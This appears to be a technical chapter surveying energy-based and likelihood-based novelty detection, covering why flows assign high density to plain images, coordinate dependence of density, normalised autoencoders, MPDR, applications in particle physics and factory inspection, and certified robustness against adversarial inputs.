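Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on one set of images and measured the density it assigned to another set (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). A flow computes its density exactly, so errors in estimating Z can't explain the results.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
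|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |

Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. It is therefore an energy in different units, and lower values indicate more familiar images. In both cases the novel images have the lower value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means that a typical house-number image has a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical test photograph.

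The whole distribution of scores shifts, so a few odd images do not account for the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. House numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either. The effect runs in one direction only, since a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

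### Why plain images have high density

Images of a single constant colour received the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. This suggests that plainer images receive higher density, and Nalisnick and colleagues derived why this happens in a simplified flow whose volume change is the same for every input. If the familiar and novel images have the same mean, and the log-density curves downwards around it, then the average log-density of a set of images is, to second order, the log-density at the mean minus a term proportional to the variance of the images, so the set with the smaller variance gets the higher density.

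Images of house numbers approximately meet these conditions. Their means are similar to those of CIFAR-10, and their variances, summed over the pixels of each colour channel, are lower (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). They therefore "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. The analysis also predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey will make an image look more familiar, and it did for both datasets.

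The same reversal happens with a density that is exactly right. If the familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution in each of 784 dimensions and the novel inputs have half that standard deviation, the novel inputs are closer to the centre, where the density is highest, and their log-density is higher by 294 on average. The standard deviation of the log-density among familiar inputs is only about 20, so the AUROC of the energy is practically zero. In one dimension it would be 0.30. The small differences in each dimension add up, so the reversal is much worse for images than for inputs with few features.

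A two-sided typicality test works in this example. It rejects inputs whose log-density is far above or below the average for familiar inputs, and the novel inputs here are about 15 standard deviations above it. The test fails if novel inputs have a log-density close to that average.

*On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) lists other explanations for low energy on novel images: background pixels that dominate the density, the influence of an image's complexity, and the mismatch between typical inputs and the inputs of highest density. It also cites work which found that flows learn low-level features, such as smoothness, that most natural images share. These explanations are compatible, since a smooth image with a plain background is also simple and has a small variance.

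### The ranking depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more general objection. The features that describe an input are one choice among many, and an invertible change of features keeps all the information but alters the density. If z = f(x), then in one dimension

density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

A change of coordinates lowers the probability density in regions it stretches and raises it in regions it squeezes, so the same input can have low density in one set of coordinates and high density in another.

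A change of variable can remove every difference in density among familiar inputs. Suppose these inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and let u = Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function, the share of familiar inputs below x. The slope of Φ is the density of x, so dividing that density by the slope gives u a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

| x | Density of x | u = Φ(x) | Density of u |
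|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.9987 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.9999997 | 1 |

In the new coordinate u, all inputs have the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate them, even though u contains the same information as x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that such a map to a uniform density exists in any number of dimensions, provided the original density is positive on a convex region.

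A different map can reverse the ranking. For any score s(x) that stays above some positive minimum, the coordinate z = ∫ p(x)/s(x) dx has density s(x). Suppose s is 0.1 for the most common 5% of the normally distributed inputs, those within 0.063 of zero, and 1 elsewhere. The new coordinate stretches this interval to a length of 0.5, and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs now rejects exactly the inputs nearest the mean.

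Requiring the network's outputs to follow a standard distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps the densities of one familiar and one novel point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A network can therefore transform its inputs into a perfect Gaussian without identifying which of them are novel.

One of their examples needs no artificial map. They draw 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black, with about 16 white ones and one or two of a particular dark grey. The black pixels spread over a colour volume of 1,000 and the white ones fill a volume of 1, which gives both a density of about 0.001. A density rule treats white and black alike and flags only the dark grey, although a person would pick out the white pixels. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.)

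The objection depends on the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's decisions should not change when the inputs are expressed in different coordinates. Classification satisfies this principle because each object keeps its label when the coordinates change. One-class detection has no labels for novel inputs, so the choice of coordinates determines which inputs count as novel. One can reject the principle and argue that some coordinates are more meaningful than others, but then one has to defend the chosen coordinates.

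### What the reference distribution decides

When a classifier is trained to distinguish familiar data from uniform noise, its ideal logit is the logarithm of the ratio of the familiar data's density to the noise density. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios for this reason.

In the normal example, the noise was uniform on Ω = [−10, 10]. Mapping the data and the noise through Φ leaves every logit unchanged, but the noise is no longer uniform because the 70% of it that lies beyond x = ±3 now occupies 0.27% of the unit interval. Fresh uniform noise on [0, 1] would instead have the same density as the mapped data, so the ideal logit would be zero everywhere.

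The energy loss behaves the same way, because the integral in Z measures volume in the chosen coordinates. With ε = 0.95 and volume measured in u, the ideal EOPE logit is 2.94 for every input.

A density ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but it requires a background distribution, which amounts to a guess about what novel inputs look like. Candidates include the familiar data with added noise, the distribution implied by a file compressor, and a broader dataset that includes the familiar one. A compressor is a sensible background for the house numbers because it also gives simple images a high density, which cancels the advantage they get from being simple.

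In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) define a novel input as one outside the support of the data distribution, where p(x) = 0. This definition does not depend on coordinates, because no invertible map can turn a zero density into a positive one. They argue that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs lie outside each other's support, since a supervised classifier separates the two perfectly. On that view, a model trained on CIFAR-10 that gives house numbers a high density has failed to learn the true density.

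Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the pixels makes both densities positive everywhere, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the support. A classifier's success at separating familiar from novel inputs is also weak evidence that they do. In the example with 784 normally distributed features, a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, although both distributions are positive everywhere. The support definition is sound for inputs that normal operation could never produce, such as a malformed connection record, but nobody can tell from a finite training set where the support ends.

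### Labels, features and bottlenecks

If the coordinates determine what counts as novel, better features should help more than better density estimation. Elflein and colleagues tested this on energy-based models trained on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and two tabular datasets, and scored each detector by the area under its precision–recall curve. The novel inputs were either natural, such as other photographs or a class left out of training, or artificial, such as noise and constant images.

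One study compared three ways of training the energy: contrastive divergence, a generator with an entropy term, and sliced score matching, which fits the slope of the log-density and needs no negative samples. Compared with normalising flows, contrastive divergence did 11.9% better on average and the generator 4.3% better, but score matching did 4.3% worse. Results varied a lot between runs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, contrastive divergence scored 60.7 on house numbers, with a standard deviation of 24.6, compared with 31.6 for a flow.

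All three methods did much better on average than the energy of an ordinary classifier, by 36% to 63%. Even so, Elflein and colleagues concluded that energy-based training has no consistent advantage over flows. They then made three changes, with these average effects over the datasets and training methods they tried:

| Change | Natural novel inputs | Artificial novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels added to the loss | +26% | −11% |
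| Training on a classifier's features | +54% | +11% |
| Narrow layers inside the network | +25% | +21% |

(These are averages of the published entries. For the first row, the paper's text gives +29.6% and −11.7%.)

Most of the gain from using labels came from Fashion-MNIST and the tabular data. On CIFAR-10, the labels made contrastive divergence 11% worse on natural inputs. Giving the labels more weight also made the density rise with distance from the data, much as confidence does in ReLU networks, which explains the worse results on artificial inputs.

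Training on a classifier's features avoided most of this trade-off. This may be because the features describe the content of an image better than pixels do, or because they are easier to sample from. Easier sampling can't be the whole explanation, because score matching, which does no sampling, also improved by more than 50% on natural inputs.

The narrow layers compress the signal to a fifth of its width after each block, which forces the network to discard detail. Adding these layers required no labels and improved detection on both kinds of input. Elflein and colleagues attribute the gain to more meaningful features, although they infer this from detection scores rather than from examining the features.

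Later work has generally taken the approach in the second row. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) trains an energy-based model only on the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from familiar images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the model matched or beat strong baselines such as the distance to the nearest training features. The coordinate problem remains in feature space, because features can also be stretched and squeezed. Pretraining on labels or large image collections makes a choice of coordinates more plausible but doesn't prove it right.

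### Negative samples that never arrive

The second cause is a failure of training, which Yoon and colleagues demonstrated in two dimensions with data from a mixture of eight Gaussians.

Contrastive divergence, which starts its chains at training inputs, left a false peak in the middle of the plot because its short chains never reached it. Persistent chains without restarts bunched together on some of the peaks, so training pushed down one group of peaks and then another, and the fitted density oscillated. Restarting a few chains from noise, as JEM did with 5% of them, spread the samples well but still gave a poor density. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to an effect found earlier in short chains that start from noise. The network learns slopes that carry noise to the data in the available number of steps, and its energy no longer represents the density.

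Ordinary autoencoders, which use no chains, have a similar weakness. The encoder compresses an input to a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training reduces the reconstruction error on familiar inputs but does nothing specifically to raise it on others. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits also rebuilt plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits.

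For example, suppose the familiar inputs lie near (1, 1) in the plane and a linear autoencoder projects each point onto the line x₁ = x₂. The error is the squared distance to the line, so the point (100, 100) has zero error and appears familiar.

### Normalised autoencoders

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues treats the reconstruction error as an energy and adds the missing penalty:

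loss = mean reconstruction error on familiar inputs + T log Z

where Z is the integral of exp(−error/T) and T is a temperature that sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows. In the linear example, every point on the line adds to Z, so the penalty pushes the error up along the parts of the line that have no data. A linear autoencoder can't respond to this, but a flexible one can.

The harder part is finding the points to push. The decoder's outputs are a good place to look, because the autoencoder usually rebuilds them well whether or not they resemble the data. Each training step therefore works as follows:

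1. Choose a random code and run a short Langevin chain in the space of codes, moving towards codes whose decoded inputs have a low reconstruction error.
2. Decode the final code into an input.
3. Run a second Langevin chain from there in the input space.
4. Lower the error on familiar inputs and raise it on the end points of the second chain.

Yoon and colleagues call this on-manifold initialisation, where the manifold is the surface formed by all the decoder's possible outputs. In the test with eight Gaussians, it recovered the density when the other starting points had failed to. The normalised autoencoder was also much less prone to reconstruct novel images than an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture when both were trained on digits. The method can still miss a low-energy region if neither chain reaches it, and it doesn't help with novel inputs whose true density is high.

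Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider want to know whether the resulting energy can be read as a density, because they need to attach a statistical meaning to an unusual collision. Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, checked this on a two-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, where the true density is known. The learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979 over a grid of points. A classifier trained to tell the model's samples from real ones reached an AUROC of 0.536, where 0.5 is chance.

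This was a fairly easy test, because the density halfway between the two clusters is only about 45 times lower than at their centres, so chains can cross between them, and the training set had 500,000 points. The errors grew with distance from the clusters, where a novelty detector has to work.

Das and colleagues therefore added an estimate of uncertainty. They replaced the fixed weights of the decoder's last layer with probability distributions and computed the energy for 100 random draws of those weights. The spread of the energies was small near the data and grew where data were scarce. Making more layers random destabilised training, so the spread reflects only uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

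They also tested the method on jets (the sprays of particles that collisions produce), whose true density is unknown. They trained two complementary normalised autoencoders and found that the difference between their energies approximately agreed with the log-likelihood ratio from a supervised classifier. A difference of energies is the logarithm of a density ratio plus a constant, so unlike each energy alone, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

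### Perturbing data along a learned surface

Manifold projection-diffusion recovery, or MPDR, uses the autoencoder differently. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, start from a familiar input instead of a random code, disturb it along the decoder's surface, and train the energy to favour the original. Each step does the following:

1. Encode a familiar input x to get its code.
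2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the code, which gives a disturbed code z̃.
3. Run a short chain in the space of codes, starting from z̃.
4. Decode the result and run a second chain in the input space.
5. Lower the energy of x and raise the energy of the final sample.

Both chains follow the energy plus an extra term,

E(x) + ‖z̃ − code of x‖² / (2σ²)

which keeps them near the disturbed code. With σ = 0.3, a code at distance 1 from z̃ is about 260 times less likely than z̃ itself if the two have equal energy. The chains therefore have only a small region to explore, and short ones suffice.

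Adding noise to the code changes an image's colours or shapes, while adding it to the pixels only makes the image grainy. The negative samples therefore resemble the data in some respects but not others, which makes them harder to reject than random noise. The extra term also measures distance between codes rather than inputs. Because an encoder discards information, many quite different inputs have nearly the same code. The second chain can in principle reach any of them, but in practice a short chain stays close to its starting point.

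Yoon and colleagues prove that this training recovers the correct density for any fixed autoencoder, given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible energy and a recovery probability that is never zero. With finite data, the choice of autoencoder matters a lot, so they draw σ at random between 0.05 and 0.3 and divide each batch among several autoencoders. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 have 1.5 to 3 million weights each, compared with about 44 million for a Glow model used in earlier work.

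A comparison in the same paper shows why the source of the negative samples matters. In each test, one handwritten digit was left out of training and served as the novel class. IGEBM, an energy-based model that uses ordinary Langevin sampling, did worse than a plain autoencoder, which lacks the penalty, on four of the five digits listed. With the 4 left out, for example, IGEBM's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.106, against 0.204 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder did worst on the 1, the simplest digit, at 0.062.

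### A trigger for a neutrino detector

Hyper-Kamiokande, a neutrino experiment in Japan, will use a huge tank of water to detect the faint light from neutrino interactions. Its data system must select within moments which stretches of data to keep. Lachner, Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues trained MPDR on detector noise alone and tested whether it could recognise simulated electrons (*Deep-learning-based low-energy trigger algorithms for the Hyper-Kamiokande experiment*, 2026).

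The task is hard because a signal is only a few extra flashes on top of the noise. With 19,746 light sensors that each fire at random 10,000 times a second, a 400-nanosecond window averages about 79 noise hits. A low-energy electron adds hits that are correlated in position and time, but the total often stays within the normal range.

For electrons of 3 MeV, the results were:

| Method | Training data | Electrons found |
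|---|---|---|
| Counting hits | none | 26.4% |
| MPDR | noise only | 31.8% |
| Supervised network | noise and simulated electrons | 76.7% |

MPDR found about a fifth more electrons than the traditional count, but still missed two-thirds of them. Part of its 45-point gap to the supervised network may come from the inputs, since the anomaly detectors did not use the charge of each hit and described the sensor positions differently. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that signal examples are very valuable when a good simulation can supply them. An advantage of training on noise alone is that errors in the simulated signal can't affect the detector. Both networks take well under a millisecond per window on a graphics processor, so speed does not rule out either.

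### Reshaping the features before sampling

Langevin sampling is slow in the feature space of a large image model because the features vary far more in some directions than in others. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the chain is unstable unless its step size is below 0.0002. At about that size, it needs roughly 5,000 steps to make real progress along the wider direction. If both directions had a standard deviation of 1, about ten steps of size 0.1 would be enough.

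*ReFP-AD* (Lendering, Akdag and colleagues, 2026) rescales the space with a second network before training the energy function. The method is for factory inspection, where one detector has to handle many kinds of product.

1. DINOv2, a pretrained image model, describes each patch of a photograph with 1,536 features.
2. The method standardises the features separately for each kind of product.
3. A rectified flow, a network that moves points along smooth paths, carries the features towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.
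4. An energy-based model learns from the transformed features, with persistent chains supplying the negative samples.
5. The novelty score of a patch is the steepness of the energy at that point, and the score of an image is the mean of its highest 1% of pixel scores.

The training loss also penalises squared energies, as in EOPE, and the slope at familiar inputs, as in HRN. Lendering and colleagues decide when to stop training the flow by checking whether the transformed features suit short chains. They also require pairwise distances to keep roughly their original order.

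On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs from 15 product categories, the AUROC was 0.986 for whole images and 0.979 for locating defects. On the 12 categories of VisA, it was 0.973 and 0.990 respectively. The whole-image scores were up to 0.108 higher than those of earlier energy-based models trained on all categories together.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the energy. If the flow produced an exact Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the ideal energy would be ‖u‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant, where u is the transformed patch. Its slope would be ‖u‖/τ², so the score would rank patches by their distance from the origin. Lendering and colleagues report that this distance alone is a strong baseline, and that the energy helps mainly on the harder categories. The flow is also a change of coordinates of the kind Le Lan and Dinh describe, so it changes which patches have low density as well as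 making patches easier to sample.

### Different energies for the same data

Even with one trained model, the definition of energy can decide the result. Tonin, Patrinos and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine*, trained a model on Fashion-MNIST whose energy is the sum of two errors. One is the error in rebuilding the image, and the other is the distance in feature space between the image and a learned subspace. They scored novel images by the sum and by the second error alone:

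| Novel images | Both errors | Feature-space error only | Energy of a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.694 | 0.997 | 0.781 |
| Simple drawn shapes | 0.116 | 0.992 | 0.637 |
| House numbers | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.906 |

When the score includes reconstruction error, the simple shapes look more familiar than clothing, probably because plain images are easy to reconstruct. The same error helps detect house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are more complicated than the training images. The same bias towards plain images therefore appears in a model that does not estimate a density. The feature-space error is the safer choice on these four sets, but finding that out requires testing on novel images.

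Results on tabular data are similar. Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, tested a deep Boltzmann machine, an older type of energy-based model with layers of hidden on–off units, on two datasets. One contains customers of a Portuguese bank, with those who accepted an offer treated as anomalies. The other is a cleaned version of the KDD network data, restricted to normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks.

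| Score | Bank customers | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine energy | 0.713 | 0.995 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Average of the two rankings | 0.745 | 0.9953 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.650 | 0.940 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance on the bank data and is tiny but consistent on the network data. Averaging the two rankings gave a small, statistically significant gain on both datasets, whereas combining the autoencoder with any of the seven other detectors did not. The errors of the two scores therefore seem to overlap only partly.

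Niimi chose the size of the hidden layers from a trial on the bank data, in which the AUROC ranged from 0.608 to 0.737, and used the size with the highest AUROC. Choosing the size this way required labelled anomalies. The detection score also leaves out an entropy term that belongs in the model's approximate log-density. Including the term made detection worse, because entropy was higher for anomalies and cancelled part of the signal.

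Preparing the data also means choosing coordinates. Niimi sorted each numerical feature into about five bins with equal shares of the data, which is a coarse version of the map u = Φ(x). A single feature then provides almost no evidence of novelty, since an enormous byte count falls into the same bin as the rest of the top fifth. That leaves combinations of features, which were enough to detect denial-of-service attacks but might not be enough for an attack that differs from normal traffic only in one extreme value.

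### Inputs designed to look familiar

The low-energy novel inputs described so far arose by accident. An attacker can search for them deliberately, using the same energy gradient that guides the chains in training. The attacker starts from a novel input, changes its features to lower the energy, and undoes any change that would defeat the attack's purpose. Training chains usually take a few dozen steps at most, whereas an attacker can take thousands and needs only one success.

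Le Lan and Dinh warn that an attacker who controls how the inputs are represented can manipulate a density-based detector's scores without changing the trained model. Fixing the scale and bounds of every feature before training prevents the simplest form of this attack.

Training on the inputs that an adversarial search finds helps near the points searched. Hein and colleagues showed this for classifier confidence around noise images, but their search had a limited budget, and a stronger one could find more high-confidence inputs.

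*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) proposes a classifier whose energy also controls how uncertain its predictions are, and reports that it detects adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong classification. This is weak evidence that it resists attacks designed to fool the detector too, because an attacker who knows about the detector can lower the energy while changing the predicted class.

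A certified bound gives a guarantee against every possible search within a given distance. The simplest kind uses a limit, L, on how much the energy can change per unit of distance. An input whose energy is m above the threshold then stays flagged within a distance of m/L. If m = 2 and L = 10, that distance is 0.2.

Another kind carries ranges through the network in place of single values. Take the small network

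E(x) = 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 3

and a novel input at (1, 0), and let the attacker change each feature by up to 0.1. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the energy lies between −1.4 and −0.6. With the threshold of −1.6 from the first section, the detector flags every version of this input that the attacker can produce.

In deep networks these ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, because the calculation treats quantities as independent when they depend on the same features. If x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the range for x − x comes out as −0.4 to 0.4, although the answer is always zero. Including the upper or lower end of the range in the training loss can keep the ranges narrow, but it restricts the functions the network can learn.

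Such a guarantee covers inputs near one novel input. It protects a system when the attacker has to stay close to a known starting point, such as a particular piece of malicious traffic that stops working if it changes much. An attacker who can choose any novel input can pick one the guarantee doesn't cover.
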